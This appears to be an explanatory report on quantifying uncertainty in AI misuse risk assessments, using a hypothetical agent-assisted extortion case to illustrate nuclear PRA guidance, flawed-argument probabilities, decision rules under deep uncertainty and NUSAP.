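Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it and aleatory if not, so two competent teams could label the same uncertainty differently. The NRC gives the example of a crack in a weld, which grows at a speed that depends on the metal and the shape of the flaw at that spot. Those conditions vary by chance across welds, but an inspector could in principle discover them for one particular weld. Both descriptions are correct, and which one to use depends on whether the question is about a weld picked at random or a particular one.

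Estimates of chance also depend on knowledge. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that engineers estimate the wind loads on a building from past records, so their estimate of the wind's randomness is only as good as those records. In a review of guidance for earthquake-hazard studies, the US National Academies asked whether such studies need to separate chance from lack of knowledge, since the amount of epistemic uncertainty changes with the models analysts select. The guidance mentioned better communication, discipline for analysts and more complete results, but the reviewers found no clear rationale in it for the separation.

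Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that machine learning researchers use these two terms for too many concepts. They found people using "aleatoric" for the randomness in a model's training data, the randomness in its test data, the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and a rough estimate of that remaining uncertainty, all of which can differ. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) agrees that the two terms are overloaded.

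Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from a decision and the loss from each possible mistake. Uncertainty is then the loss that decision-makers expect from the best choice given their beliefs. If the task is to guess a number and the penalty is the squared error, this expected loss is the variance. The reducible part is how much the expected loss would fall, on average, after more data. It therefore depends on which data the decision-makers plan to collect and how they learn from them.

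In the extortion case, whether the doubt counts as reducible depends on the testing plan. Suppose the assessors plan ten trial attempts against the security product, under conditions that match real ones. A single success would show that the rate is 0.2. Ten failures would lower the probability of that rate from 50% to about 10%. Averaged over the possible results, the trial would cut the knowledge term from 4 to about 0.8. Running the same ten trials on a practice network without the product would leave the term at 4, so the doubt would be irreducible under that plan.

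Given these criticisms, assessors cannot claim that an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic in itself, but they can still use the calculation. Bickford Smith and colleagues, who write about machine-learning predictions rather than risk assessments, also divide uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts once someone has specified the decision and the data. Assessors need to add a record of their choice. For each uncertain quantity, they can note whether they drew it in the outer or the inner loop, which attempts share it, and what evidence would reduce the uncertainty.

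A reviewer can then test whether the choice of label mattered. PNNL, a US government laboratory, reports a view among risk analysts that ambiguity about the labels is unimportant unless it affects findings relevant to a decision. The laboratory set out to check this by categorising the uncertainties in a reactor study in different ways. In the extortion case, moving the success rate from the outer loop to the inner one, so that the computer draws a new value for each attempt, lowers the chance of five or more successes from 19% to 4%. With a limit of 10%, this reverses the decision, so the developer needs to see the reason for the choice.

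### Where an adversary's decisions belong

Unlike a valve, criminals choose their targets and methods and change them when something stops working. The NRC lists sabotage and terrorism among the known sources of completeness uncertainty. An assessment of reactor accidents can leave them out and still be useful, but a misuse threat model consists of intentional acts, so its assessors have to include the adversary's decisions somewhere in the calculation.

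Whether attacks belong in the inner loop depends on how the decisions to attack are made. If many small groups decide independently, their choices behave much like chance, so a yearly rate in the inner loop is a fair description even though every group has its reasons. If the number of attempts varies in this way around an average of 20, instead of being fixed at 20, and the success rate is known to be 0.1, the chance of five or more successes rises only from 4% to 5%.

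Groups that read the same forums and buy the same tools do not decide independently. If a published method could triple the number of attempts, the assessors might consider averages of 10 and 30 attempts a year equally likely. The overall average is still 20, but the chance of five or more successes rises to 9%. The method's popularity belongs in the outer loop because it is unknown and affects all the groups. The plan of a single capable group, such as a state's intelligence service, also belongs there because it is already a fact that somebody could discover.

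Neither loop suits an adversary who reacts to the developer's choices. If criminals would switch to the agent only after the developer released it without identity checks, their decision depends on the choice the assessment is meant to inform. Drawing that decision at random would average years with checks and years without them, and the result would describe neither policy. The assessors should instead run the whole simulation once for each release option, with a stated assumption about how criminals would respond to it, and represent their uncertainty about that response in the outer loop of each run.

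## Allowing for a wrong argument or a missing scenario

A two-level simulation doesn't account for mistakes in its own structure or for kinds of attack that nobody thought of. US nuclear operators have to deal with both problems when they use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a calculation built from fault trees and event trees, to justify changing a plant. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains how to handle these problems and what the NRC expects operators to write down.

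### What nuclear analysts must record

The guidance separates parameter, model and completeness uncertainty because analysts treat each one differently.

Analysts give a parameter, such as a pump's failure rate, a probability distribution and carry it through the calculation. They compare the average result with the regulator's limit and describe how parameter uncertainty affects it. They also have to check whether several inputs come from the same data. Suppose that in the extortion case, one test is used to estimate the agent's chance of passing the second stage and its chance of passing the third. The test shows only that both chances are 0.1 or both are 0.5, with equal probability. Each chance averages 0.3, so an analyst who overlooks the shared data would multiply the averages and get 0.09. The product is actually either 0.01 or 0.25, which averages 0.13, so the analyst's estimate is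 about 30% too low.

Experts have no agreed way to model some processes, such as how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave when they lose cooling. For each such model uncertainty, analysts record which part of the calculation it affects, what approach or assumption they chose, how that choice changes the result, and whether it errs on the side of caution. They record the last point because a cautious assumption can exaggerate one danger and make another look unimportant. They then rerun the calculation with credible alternatives. If an alternative could bring the result up to the limit, they must justify the decision in spite of it.

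They can avoid this work by using a "consensus model", one that has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely adopted in the industry. AI assessors rarely have that option. Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus even on which type of model suits which class of AI risk.

When analysts know they have left something out, they can extend the model or show that the omission cannot matter. Sometimes common sense is enough, as when ruling out avalanches for a plant in a desert. Otherwise they can make a bounding calculation, which assumes the worst credible outcome and an upper limit on its likelihood. One cut-off in the guidance lets them drop any initiating event that happens less than once in 100 million years on average. They must document the basis for each exclusion. This procedure cannot address omissions that nobody has recognised, which Drouin and colleagues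 leave to other protections, such as safety margins.

A claim that something happens less than once in 100 million years is only as reliable as the argument behind it, and the chance that an analyst has made a mistake is surely greater than one in 100 million.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this problem into a formula. A scientific argument gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

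P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first product is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is unsound, multiplied by the chance that it is unsound.

Suppose the assessors in the extortion case ask whether one attack could cause a nationwide cascade, spreading through software that thousands of companies share until hospitals and banks stop working. They argue that the attack would have to get past several separate defences, and put the chance at one in a million a year. They also think there is a 1% chance that this argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is one in a thousand a year. The total is

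P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The total is about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the stated figure. About 90% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so refining the original calculation would hardly change it. In a two-level simulation, the possible flaw in the argument belongs in the outer loop, because it would affect every year.

The correction matters mainly for very low figures. If the assessors had put the risk at 10% a year, a 1% chance of a flaw in their argument could not have raised it above 10.9%. Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument can in principle lower an estimate as well as raise it, but when the estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher.

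An argument can be flawed in its theory, its model or its calculations. Engineers lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but an inadequate model. They left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old relied on an inadequate theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The NRC's category of model uncertainty covers choices that analysts know they have made, so it would not have prompted Kelvin to doubt his physics.

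### How often arguments fail

There are almost no statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues used figures from other fields. Journals in the medical database MEDLINE had retracted about 6 papers per 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Hospital staff make dosing errors at a rate of about 1–2%, even though they have strong reasons to be careful.

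These rates measure different things. Most of the errors in the two journals were slips in rounding or copying, which need not affect a paper's conclusion. Some papers are retracted for fraud, and many seriously flawed papers are never retracted. The evidence makes a 1 in 100 chance of a flaw plausible and a 1 in a million chance very hard to believe, but an assessor can't use it to choose between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

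### The particle colliders

The best-documented test case is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Critics feared that it might produce a hypothetical form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, yet the Moon and the stars have survived. One analysis based on this argument put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the analysis. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the analysis would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one, which is more than a million times that limit.

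The safety case did contain a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because even in a universe where planets were constantly being destroyed, any observer would live on one that had survived. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. Experts had missed a flaw in an important argument, which is the kind of error the formula allows for, but correcting it did not reveal a greater danger.

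For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from a tolerable risk. A disaster would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the second product in the formula had to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument that it was that low. They concluded that CERN's safety report should not be treated as the final safety assessment.

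Assessors can use the same backward calculation to avoid guessing the risk if the argument is flawed. If the developer will accept a cascade risk of 1 in 100,000 a year and the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the annual risk given a flaw must be below about 9 in 10,000. Assessors can then ask whether anyone is prepared to defend that figure.

### Two guesses and a very flexible answer

The added numbers have a large effect on the result. In the following table, each row multiplies both guesses by ten.

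| Chance of a flaw | Yearly risk if flawed | Total yearly risk | Compared with the stated one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in a million | 1.1 times |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million | 11 times |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | about 1,000 in a million | about 1,000 times |

Someone who wants to release the agent can choose the top row, and someone who wants to stop it can choose the bottom one. The method could also inflate any small risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related objection, called "Pascal's mugging", that if tiny probabilities count, anybody could block almost anything by claiming it might cause a big enough disaster. The paper replies that people who worry about AI claim probabilities that are far from tiny. That reply doesn't apply to the cascade, which the assessors themselves put at one in a million.

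Ord and colleagues consider dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out. A cascade does have a plausible mechanism, so the assessors need evidence for their estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed. That estimate should be what they would believe if they had never seen the argument. If the country has gone 30 years without a cascade, that record alone shows (with 95% confidence) only that the yearly rate is below about 10%. The assessors need some further reason to put it at one in a thousand. If they have none, they may have to do without a total.

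A second, independent argument is the best way to reduce the added risk. Giddings and Mangano used several for the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. They argued that any microscopic black holes would evaporate. If the black holes did not evaporate, known physics suggested that they could not lose their electric charge either, and charged black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. Even if both arguments failed, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

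In the extortion case, two independent arguments that each have a 1% chance of a flaw would both be flawed only 1 time in 10,000, and the total would fall from 11 in a million to 1.1 in a million. But if both arguments assume that companies keep backups out of an attacker's reach, and that assumption has a 0.5% chance of being false, the total is about 6 in a million, even if the rest of the reasoning is sound. Assessors who lower their estimate because of a second argument should therefore list the assumptions it shares with the first.

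A track record of similar arguments can replace a guess about how likely an argument is to be flawed, but a convincing record needs many cases. Reviewers who checked 300 similar arguments and found no serious flaw could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% are seriously flawed. No AI developer has such a record. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether the same model correctly predicts smaller, more frequent disasters. If the cascade model implies three regional outages a year and the country has had none in ten years, something is wrong with the model. They also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and setting a team that looks for danger against one that tries to assess it objectively. They expect these measures to cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude in many cases, but give no data on how often that happens.

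The assessors can also set a floor, a probability below which they will not go. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk, gave a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. The chance that this figure was wrong was vastly greater than the figure itself. With a floor of 1 in 100,000, the developer's assessors would write "no more than about 1 in 100,000 a year; the evidence does not support a lower figure". Lotteries are a fair exception, because their operators design the mechanism and run it repeatedly. Setting a floor still takes judgement, but assessors who set it before they see the results can't adjust it to suit each scenario. Assessors should not add floor values together. A hundred scenarios reported at the floor would add up to 1 in 1,000, and most of that total might reflect only the limits of the method.

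### Searching for scenarios that nobody listed

The formula accounts for flaws in an argument about a scenario that somebody has already described. Assessors have to search for missing scenarios, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* surveys the techniques that engineers use to find them.

In a hazard and operability study, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each feature of a system to find ways the system could depart from its intended behaviour. Assessors could adapt this to the extortion chain. "No payment" suggests attackers who want to destroy data and never ask for money. "More targets" suggests a break-in at one software supplier that reaches thousands of customers, and "less skill" suggests people who could not have attacked anybody without the agent. The structured what-if technique uses looser questions, such as what would happen if the attack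 began on a public holiday. In failure mode and effects analysis, the team asks how each component of the system could fail and what would follow. For an AI developer, the components include the safeguards, and Anthropic has found a previously unnoticed gap in its own.

Assessors can also start from the harm and work back to possible causes, for example by drawing a fishbone diagram with the harm at the head and the causes as bones. This suits cases where little is known, but it works poorly for causes that reinforce each other, such as competition between developers. Jackson and colleagues describe a newer method that works in both directions. Assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do, trace each forward to possible harms, and then trace the harms back. Because they don't start from well-known attack scenarios, they may find combinations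 that nobody has discussed, provided those combinations fit the method's categories.

Published lists of AI risks save time and reduce blind spots, but a long list can look complete when it isn't. Incident databases record what has already gone wrong, so they can't include unprecedented events. Many also depend on voluntary reports, which favour events that attract publicity. Records of software vulnerabilities rarely show whether an AI system played a part, according to Jackson and colleagues.

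Two teams that search separately can estimate how many scenarios they have missed, much as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose one team lists 12 scenarios and the other lists 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all scenarios, the total is 20, so the teams have found 16 and missed four. This assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. People with similar training tend to think of the same obvious scenarios and miss the same obscure ones, so the real number missing is probably higher.

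Even a thorough search can't show that the list of scenarios is complete. The assessors should record who searched, when and how, and what they considered but excluded. For the uncertainty that remains, Drouin and colleagues recommend monitoring, feedback and corrective action alongside safety margins. A developer that releases the agent in stages could similarly check at each stage for uses that match no scenario in the threat model.

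## Deciding whether a probability can be given

A search for missing scenarios may turn up an attack that nobody has ever carried out. Assessors then have to say how likely it is, perhaps without records, an accepted model or agreement among experts. EFSA prefers a number wherever its experts can give one. Economists and statisticians have argued for a century about whether people can always give a probability.

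### Knight and Keynes

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A champagne maker who loses a steady share of bottles to bursting can count the loss as a production cost. An entrepreneur who builds a factory for a new product has too few similar decisions to work out a failure rate. Knight used this distinction to explain why profit exists. He argued that if people could measure every chance, competition would drive profit to zero, so profit is a reward for bearing uncertainty that nobody can measure.

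John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) defined a probability as the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion. It argued that people cannot always measure this support, or even tell which of two conclusions has more of it. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, a walker may have no rational basis for calling rain more likely than not, less likely than not, or equally likely. Keynes also distinguished probability from the "weight" of the evidence, meaning how much relevant evidence there is. Two assessors may both say 10%, one after a hundred tests and the other after two conversations, but the first estimate has far more weight.

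### Ellsberg's urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices that do not fit any set of probabilities. In its best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | Exactly 1/3 |
| Black | Somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
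| Black or yellow | Exactly 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they were following probabilities, the first preference would mean that P(red) > P(black), and the second that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of the second inequality gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first.

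Some people prefer bets whose odds they know. Ellsberg considered their behaviour deliberate and orderly, and concluded that nobody could infer meaningful probabilities from it. In his account, they do not expect the worst, but they act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. Risk assessors may be tempted to do the same by raising a probability as a precaution without saying so. That hides a choice that belongs to the decision-makers, who need the best estimate and its range to decide how much they would give up to avoid unknown odds.

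### What a release decision implies

The opposing, Bayesian view is that a rational person always has a probability, whether or not they state it. According to *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, the statistician Savage made a compelling case in 1954 that people should behave as though their beliefs were personal probabilities. On Savage's principles, the usual choices in the urn example are a mistake. A yellow ball wins under both "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", so it gives no reason to prefer either bet, which leaves the same choice between red and black as in the first pair.

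The Bayesian argument applies directly to release decisions. Suppose the developer in the extortion case can release the agent, restrict it to vetted customers or hold it back. The assessors consider three levels of uplift to criminals. The losses below are invented and include both harm to victims and the benefits that customers and defenders would miss.

| Option | Uplift is nil | Uplift is moderate | Uplift is severe |
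|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Restricted release | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Hold back | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Suppose for now that only nil and severe uplift are possible, and let p be the probability that uplift is severe. The expected loss is 100p for release and 10(1 − p) + 30p = 10 + 20p for restricted release. Release is better when 100p < 10 + 20p, so when p is below 12.5%. If a developer wants to minimize expected loss and releases the agent, it has acted as if severe uplift were less than 12.5% likely, even if its assessors refused to give a probability.

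Bayesians are right that the developer is making a bet either way. But the decision shows only that the implied probability is below 12.5%, and even that depends on the losses. If the loss from severe uplift after a release were 400 instead of 100, the same decision would imply a probability below about 2.6%. The implied number also doesn't have to be well founded. Savage's principles require a person's choices to be consistent with one another, but consistent choices can still rest on a badly wrong probability. Two developers could look at the same evidence and make opposite decisions, each in line with its own probability. Readers of a risk assessment therefore need to know what evidence supports a number and whether other competent people accept it.

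### Testing whether a number is well founded

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines deep uncertainty to include disagreement as well as ignorance, so a committee can face it even if every member has a confident estimate. The definition does not specify how much disagreement is enough to qualify, but assessors can ask four questions to help decide.

*Do competent experts differ by orders of magnitude?* *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which sceptics put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a more concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn suspects that imprecise terms cause some of this disagreement, so assessors should first check that everyone is answering the same question. If the gap remains, averaging will not resolve it. The ordinary average of those two figures is about 13%, while the geometric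 average, which many forecasters use for small probabilities, is 1.6%, so the result would depend largely on which average the assessors chose.

*Do defensible models predict opposite effects?* One model of the extortion case might predict more successful attacks because the agent helps criminals break in. Another might predict fewer because defenders use the agent to find and repair weaknesses first. Averaging the two could give almost no effect, which neither model predicts, so the assessors should report both results.

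*Is there a reference class?* A reference class is a group of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a rate. Lohn points out that computer intrusions are common enough to yield statistics, whereas existential risks from AI have no history of repeated events. The extortion case falls in between, because there are records of past extortion but none involving this agent. The assessors might compare it with earlier hacking tools or with earlier AI agents. If those two classes gave rates of 2% and 20%, the answer would depend mainly on which class the assessors picked, so they would have to report both rates.

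*Would the decision change within the range?* If the assessors put the probability of severe uplift between 1% and 10%, release is the better choice even if the experts disagree tenfold, because the whole range lies below the 12.5% threshold. A range of 11% to 14% is much narrower but leaves the decision open because it includes values on both sides of the threshold.

Assessors can reasonably give a single probability when a reference class exists and the experts roughly agree. If the experts disagree but can defend upper and lower bounds, the assessors can give an interval. If the experts cannot defend any bounds, or if the models give opposite results, the assessors need a method that doesn't start from a probability.

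### Intervals and break-even probabilities

Suppose the assessors can defend only a *probability interval* for severe uplift, with a lower probability of 5% and an upper probability of 30%. If they still assume that the alternative is no uplift, they can calculate each option's expected loss at both ends of the interval.

| Option | Expected loss at 5% | Expected loss at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 5 | 30 |
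| Restricted release | 11 | 16 |
| Hold back | 25 | 25 |

Restricted release is better than holding back across the whole interval, and would remain so until severe uplift was 75% likely. But release is better than restricted release in only part of the interval. The assessors should write: "Release has the lower expected loss if severe uplift is less than 12.5% likely, and restricted release does if it is more likely than that. Our evidence supports a range of 5% to 30%, so it does not settle the choice." If they reported only the midpoint, 17.5%, they would seem to have settled the choice in favour of restricted release, though they had no further evidence.

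The 12.5% is a *break-even probability*, the probability at which two options have the same expected loss. Assessors can calculate it before anybody estimates how likely severe uplift is. Experts then only have to judge whether the probability is above or below 12.5%, which is easier than estimating it. The break-even figure depends on the losses assumed, so assessors should repeat the calculation with the losses that other parties would use.

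The comparison also depends on which outcomes are listed. If moderate uplift has probability m and severe uplift has probability s, release has the lower expected loss only when 15m + 80s < 10. With no chance of moderate uplift, the break-even probability of severe uplift is 12.5%, as before. With a 40% chance of moderate uplift, it falls to 5%, and restricted release is at least as good as release across the whole interval, so leaving out the moderate case made the decision look closer than it was.

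### Choosing without probabilities

If the assessors cannot defend even an interval, they can compare the options by regret. Regret is the difference between an option's loss and the smallest loss possible in the same circumstances. For instance, if uplift is severe, releasing the agent has a loss of 100 and the smallest possible loss is 25, so releasing it has a regret of 100 − 25 = 75.

| Option | Regret if nil | Regret if moderate | Regret if severe | Largest regret | Largest loss |
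|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 5 | 75 | 75 | 100 |
| Restricted release | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Hold back | 25 | 10 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

A developer that wants to minimize its maximum regret should choose restricted release, which has a maximum regret of 10. One that wants to minimize its maximum loss should hold the agent back, which limits the loss to 25. The assessors can't tell the developer which rule to use, but they can show that the two rules lead to different decisions.

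Both rules ignore probability, so a severe outcome counts as much at one in a million as at one in two. Another weakness of the regret rule is that adding an option can change the ranking of the old ones. Suppose the developer could also pay to strengthen companies' networks before any release, with losses of 60 if uplift is nil, 40 if it is moderate and 0 if it is severe. The smallest possible loss under severe uplift is now 0, which raises the largest regret for restricted release to 30. The largest regret for holding back stays at 25, and for the new option it is 60. The rule now favours holding back, although nobody wants the option that changed the result. The developer should therefore settle the list of options before anyone calculates regrets, and the assessors should publish it.

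Three levels of uplift are also very few compared with the hundreds to millions of scenarios that analysts generate by computer in *robust decision making*, which Lempert and colleagues developed. Each scenario combines one guess about how the world works with one choice of strategy. Analysts look for a strategy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of these scenarios, judged by the different values that people bring to the decision. The computer searches for cases in which a promising strategy fails, and people use those failures to design a better one.

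Lempert and colleagues tried this on global sustainable development. They found that no fixed strategy was robust and turned to strategies that change as new information arrives. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes a "safety valve" for climate policy that ensures emissions fall but keeps the cost from rising too high. In the extortion case, the analysts could vary the losses, the number of attempts and the way criminals respond. They might find that restricted release does badly whenever vetted customers resell their access. The developer could then add usage monitoring and a rule for withdrawing access, and the analysts would rerun the scenarios.

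The method still requires judgement about likelihood, because somebody has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include. Leaving a scenario out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. If a report says that a strategy succeeds in 90% of the scenarios, readers may take this to mean a 90% chance of success, which would be right only if every scenario were equally likely. Even a million scenarios will share the same omissions if they all come from one computer model.

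### Lohn's Belief and Plausibility

In a May 2026 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn recommends keeping the probability and also asking how strong the evidence is that the harm will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your *Belief* in a star on the next roll is 1/6, because you know of one star. The *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank. The difference, 3/6, is ignorance. Lohn writes the assessment as a triplet of certainty for, certainty against and ignorance, here [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], and calculates the probability as the first number divided by the sum of the first two, which gives 1/3. That assumes stars are as common on the unseen sides as on the seen ones. Assuming instead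 that each unseen side has an even chance of a star gives 42%.

This assumption could change the release decision. Suppose the assessors' triplet for severe uplift is [0.05, 0.70, 0.25]. Belief is then 5% and Plausibility 30%, the same figures as the interval above. Lohn's formula gives a probability of 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%, which favours release. Splitting the ignorance evenly gives 17.5%, which favours restriction. A reader who sees the whole triplet can tell that the answer depends on what the assessors assumed about things they don't know.

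Triplets can also help show what people disagree about. Lohn shows that the sceptics at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25% could in principle have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics' triplet would be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they do not know. However, nobody had asked the two groups for triplets, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest different levels of Belief.

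The main difficulty is combining experts' judgements. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to a catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, while another assigns 20% and 80%. Multiplying their judgements gives 3% for agreement on catastrophe, 68% for agreement on no catastrophe and 29% for conflict. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2%. Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If the experts instead meant the remaining 85% and 80% to express ignorance, both rules give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. Both rules also assume that the experts are judging independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, the analyst needs a different calculation that looks for a compromise between their judgements.

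Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming. The answers might also be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have more practice estimating probabilities. Lohn's case rests on clearer communication, and an assessor can get most of that benefit by asking the two extra questions and printing each expert's triplet without combining them.

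### Scenarios for underwriters

Lohn's questions only help with harms that have already been identified. *Dark Speculation* proposes a procedure that also finds new ones. The procedure builds on an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack. In one year's scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and the description gives the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

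For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed account of a catastrophe and pass it to a separate group of insurance underwriters, who would estimate its probability and cost. Underwriters who did not write the frightening story are freer to call it improbable. As they worked, they would also update their estimates for actual events. The agency would then combine the results, publish them with the scenario and begin another round.

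The paper includes a mathematical model of what analysts miss if they wait for events to happen. An imagined attack with a 2% chance each year and a cost of $500 million adds $10 million to the expected yearly loss. Analysts who had only a 30% chance of thinking of it without the procedure would underestimate the yearly loss by $7 million on average. This result follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, including that underwriters' errors about cost average out to zero. If underwriters overestimated the cost of every dramatic story, each round could make the total less accurate. The paper discusses this possibility but includes no trial of how real underwriters would behave.

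The government exercise is also an incomplete precedent. Insurers in that exercise estimate what an attack would cost if it happened, which they can do from property values and medical bills, but not how likely the attack is. If underwriters were asked for the probability of an unprecedented AI catastrophe, they would have no better reference class than anyone else, so their figures would need the same tests as an assessor's. The procedure is more useful for filling gaps in a list of scenarios than for solving Knight's problem.

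*Dark Speculation* lists other limits. Writers may favour scenarios that resemble familiar ones. The model treats catastrophes as independent, although one newly discovered weakness could set off a series of attacks. Published scenarios might give criminals ideas, and an AI system with harmful goals might choose actions that nobody had described. These risks are a reason to keep some scenarios private.

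### When "deep uncertainty" becomes an excuse

A developer can argue that there is no case for restricting the agent because nobody knows the risk, and a critic can use the same claim to argue that the developer must not release it, but neither has compared the options. Popper and colleagues observe that when there is too much uncertainty for methods such as cost-benefit analysis to work, people often do nothing or take steps that worsen the long-term outlook.

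Excessive precaution can also rest on faulty reasoning. *Dark Speculation* warns that a horrific imagined outcome does not by itself justify the most restrictive response, and that the exercise must also consider how people would probably respond to the danger. If critics may assign an unlimited loss to releasing the agent regardless of probability, the developer can do the same for withholding it, perhaps by imagining a foreign attack that only the agent could have stopped. The rule would then forbid both choices. Plausibility can be misused in a similar way. Lohn expects that alarmingly high figures may prompt more aggressive policy, but an unstudied harm can have a Plausibility close to 100% because nobody has collected evidence against it.

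Assessors can make the term "deep uncertainty" harder to misuse by applying it to a specific quantity. Uplift may be deeply uncertain while the number of extortion attempts and the cost of a typical attack are fairly well known, and those two figures still limit the estimate. Where experts disagree, the document should report the disagreement and the options that remain reasonable under every view. Where a safety argument gives a very low probability, the chance that the argument is wrong may set a higher upper limit on the risk.

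The developer also has to say what would change its decision. In the simple case with only nil and severe uplift, it could restrict the agent for six months while it runs a realistic trial. It would then release the agent fully if the top of the interval fell below 12.5%, and withdraw it if the bottom rose above 75%. Anyone who suspected the developer of making excuses could check after six months whether it had run the trial and kept to these limits.

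## Rating the knowledge behind a number with NUSAP

The developer's six-month trial would give the assessors a new range for severe uplift, but a range does not show how good the evidence behind it is. Keynes recognized that two equal estimates can rest on very different amounts of evidence. In 1990, Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed that scientists who advise governments use a notation called NUSAP to record the quality of a number's origins next to the number.

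*Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research* (Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1992) gives the example of a marksman with faulty sights, whose shots land close together but far from the bullseye. A spectator can see the mistake, but in most research nobody can see the target. Scientists can measure how tightly their readings cluster, but they have to judge from experience how close the readings are to the truth. A reliable method can also give widely scattered readings, so neither property implies the other.

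The scientists who make a measurement usually know its weaknesses, but people who receive the number from them tend to assume it is good. An adviser who explains every doubt in prose will lose most readers, but leaving the doubts out may make the adviser seem too certain. Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted a way to express these doubts that was short enough to fit in a table.

### Five parts of an entry

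NUSAP stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The 20 attempts a year in the extortion case might look like this:

| Part | What it records | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | The number, with no more digits than the spread justifies | 20 |
| Unit | What the number counts | Attempts a year |
| Spread | How inexact it is | ±50%, or 10 to 30 |
| Assessment | How reliable it is overall, here from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
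| Pedigree | Scores for how people produced it | 3, 2, 1, 2 |

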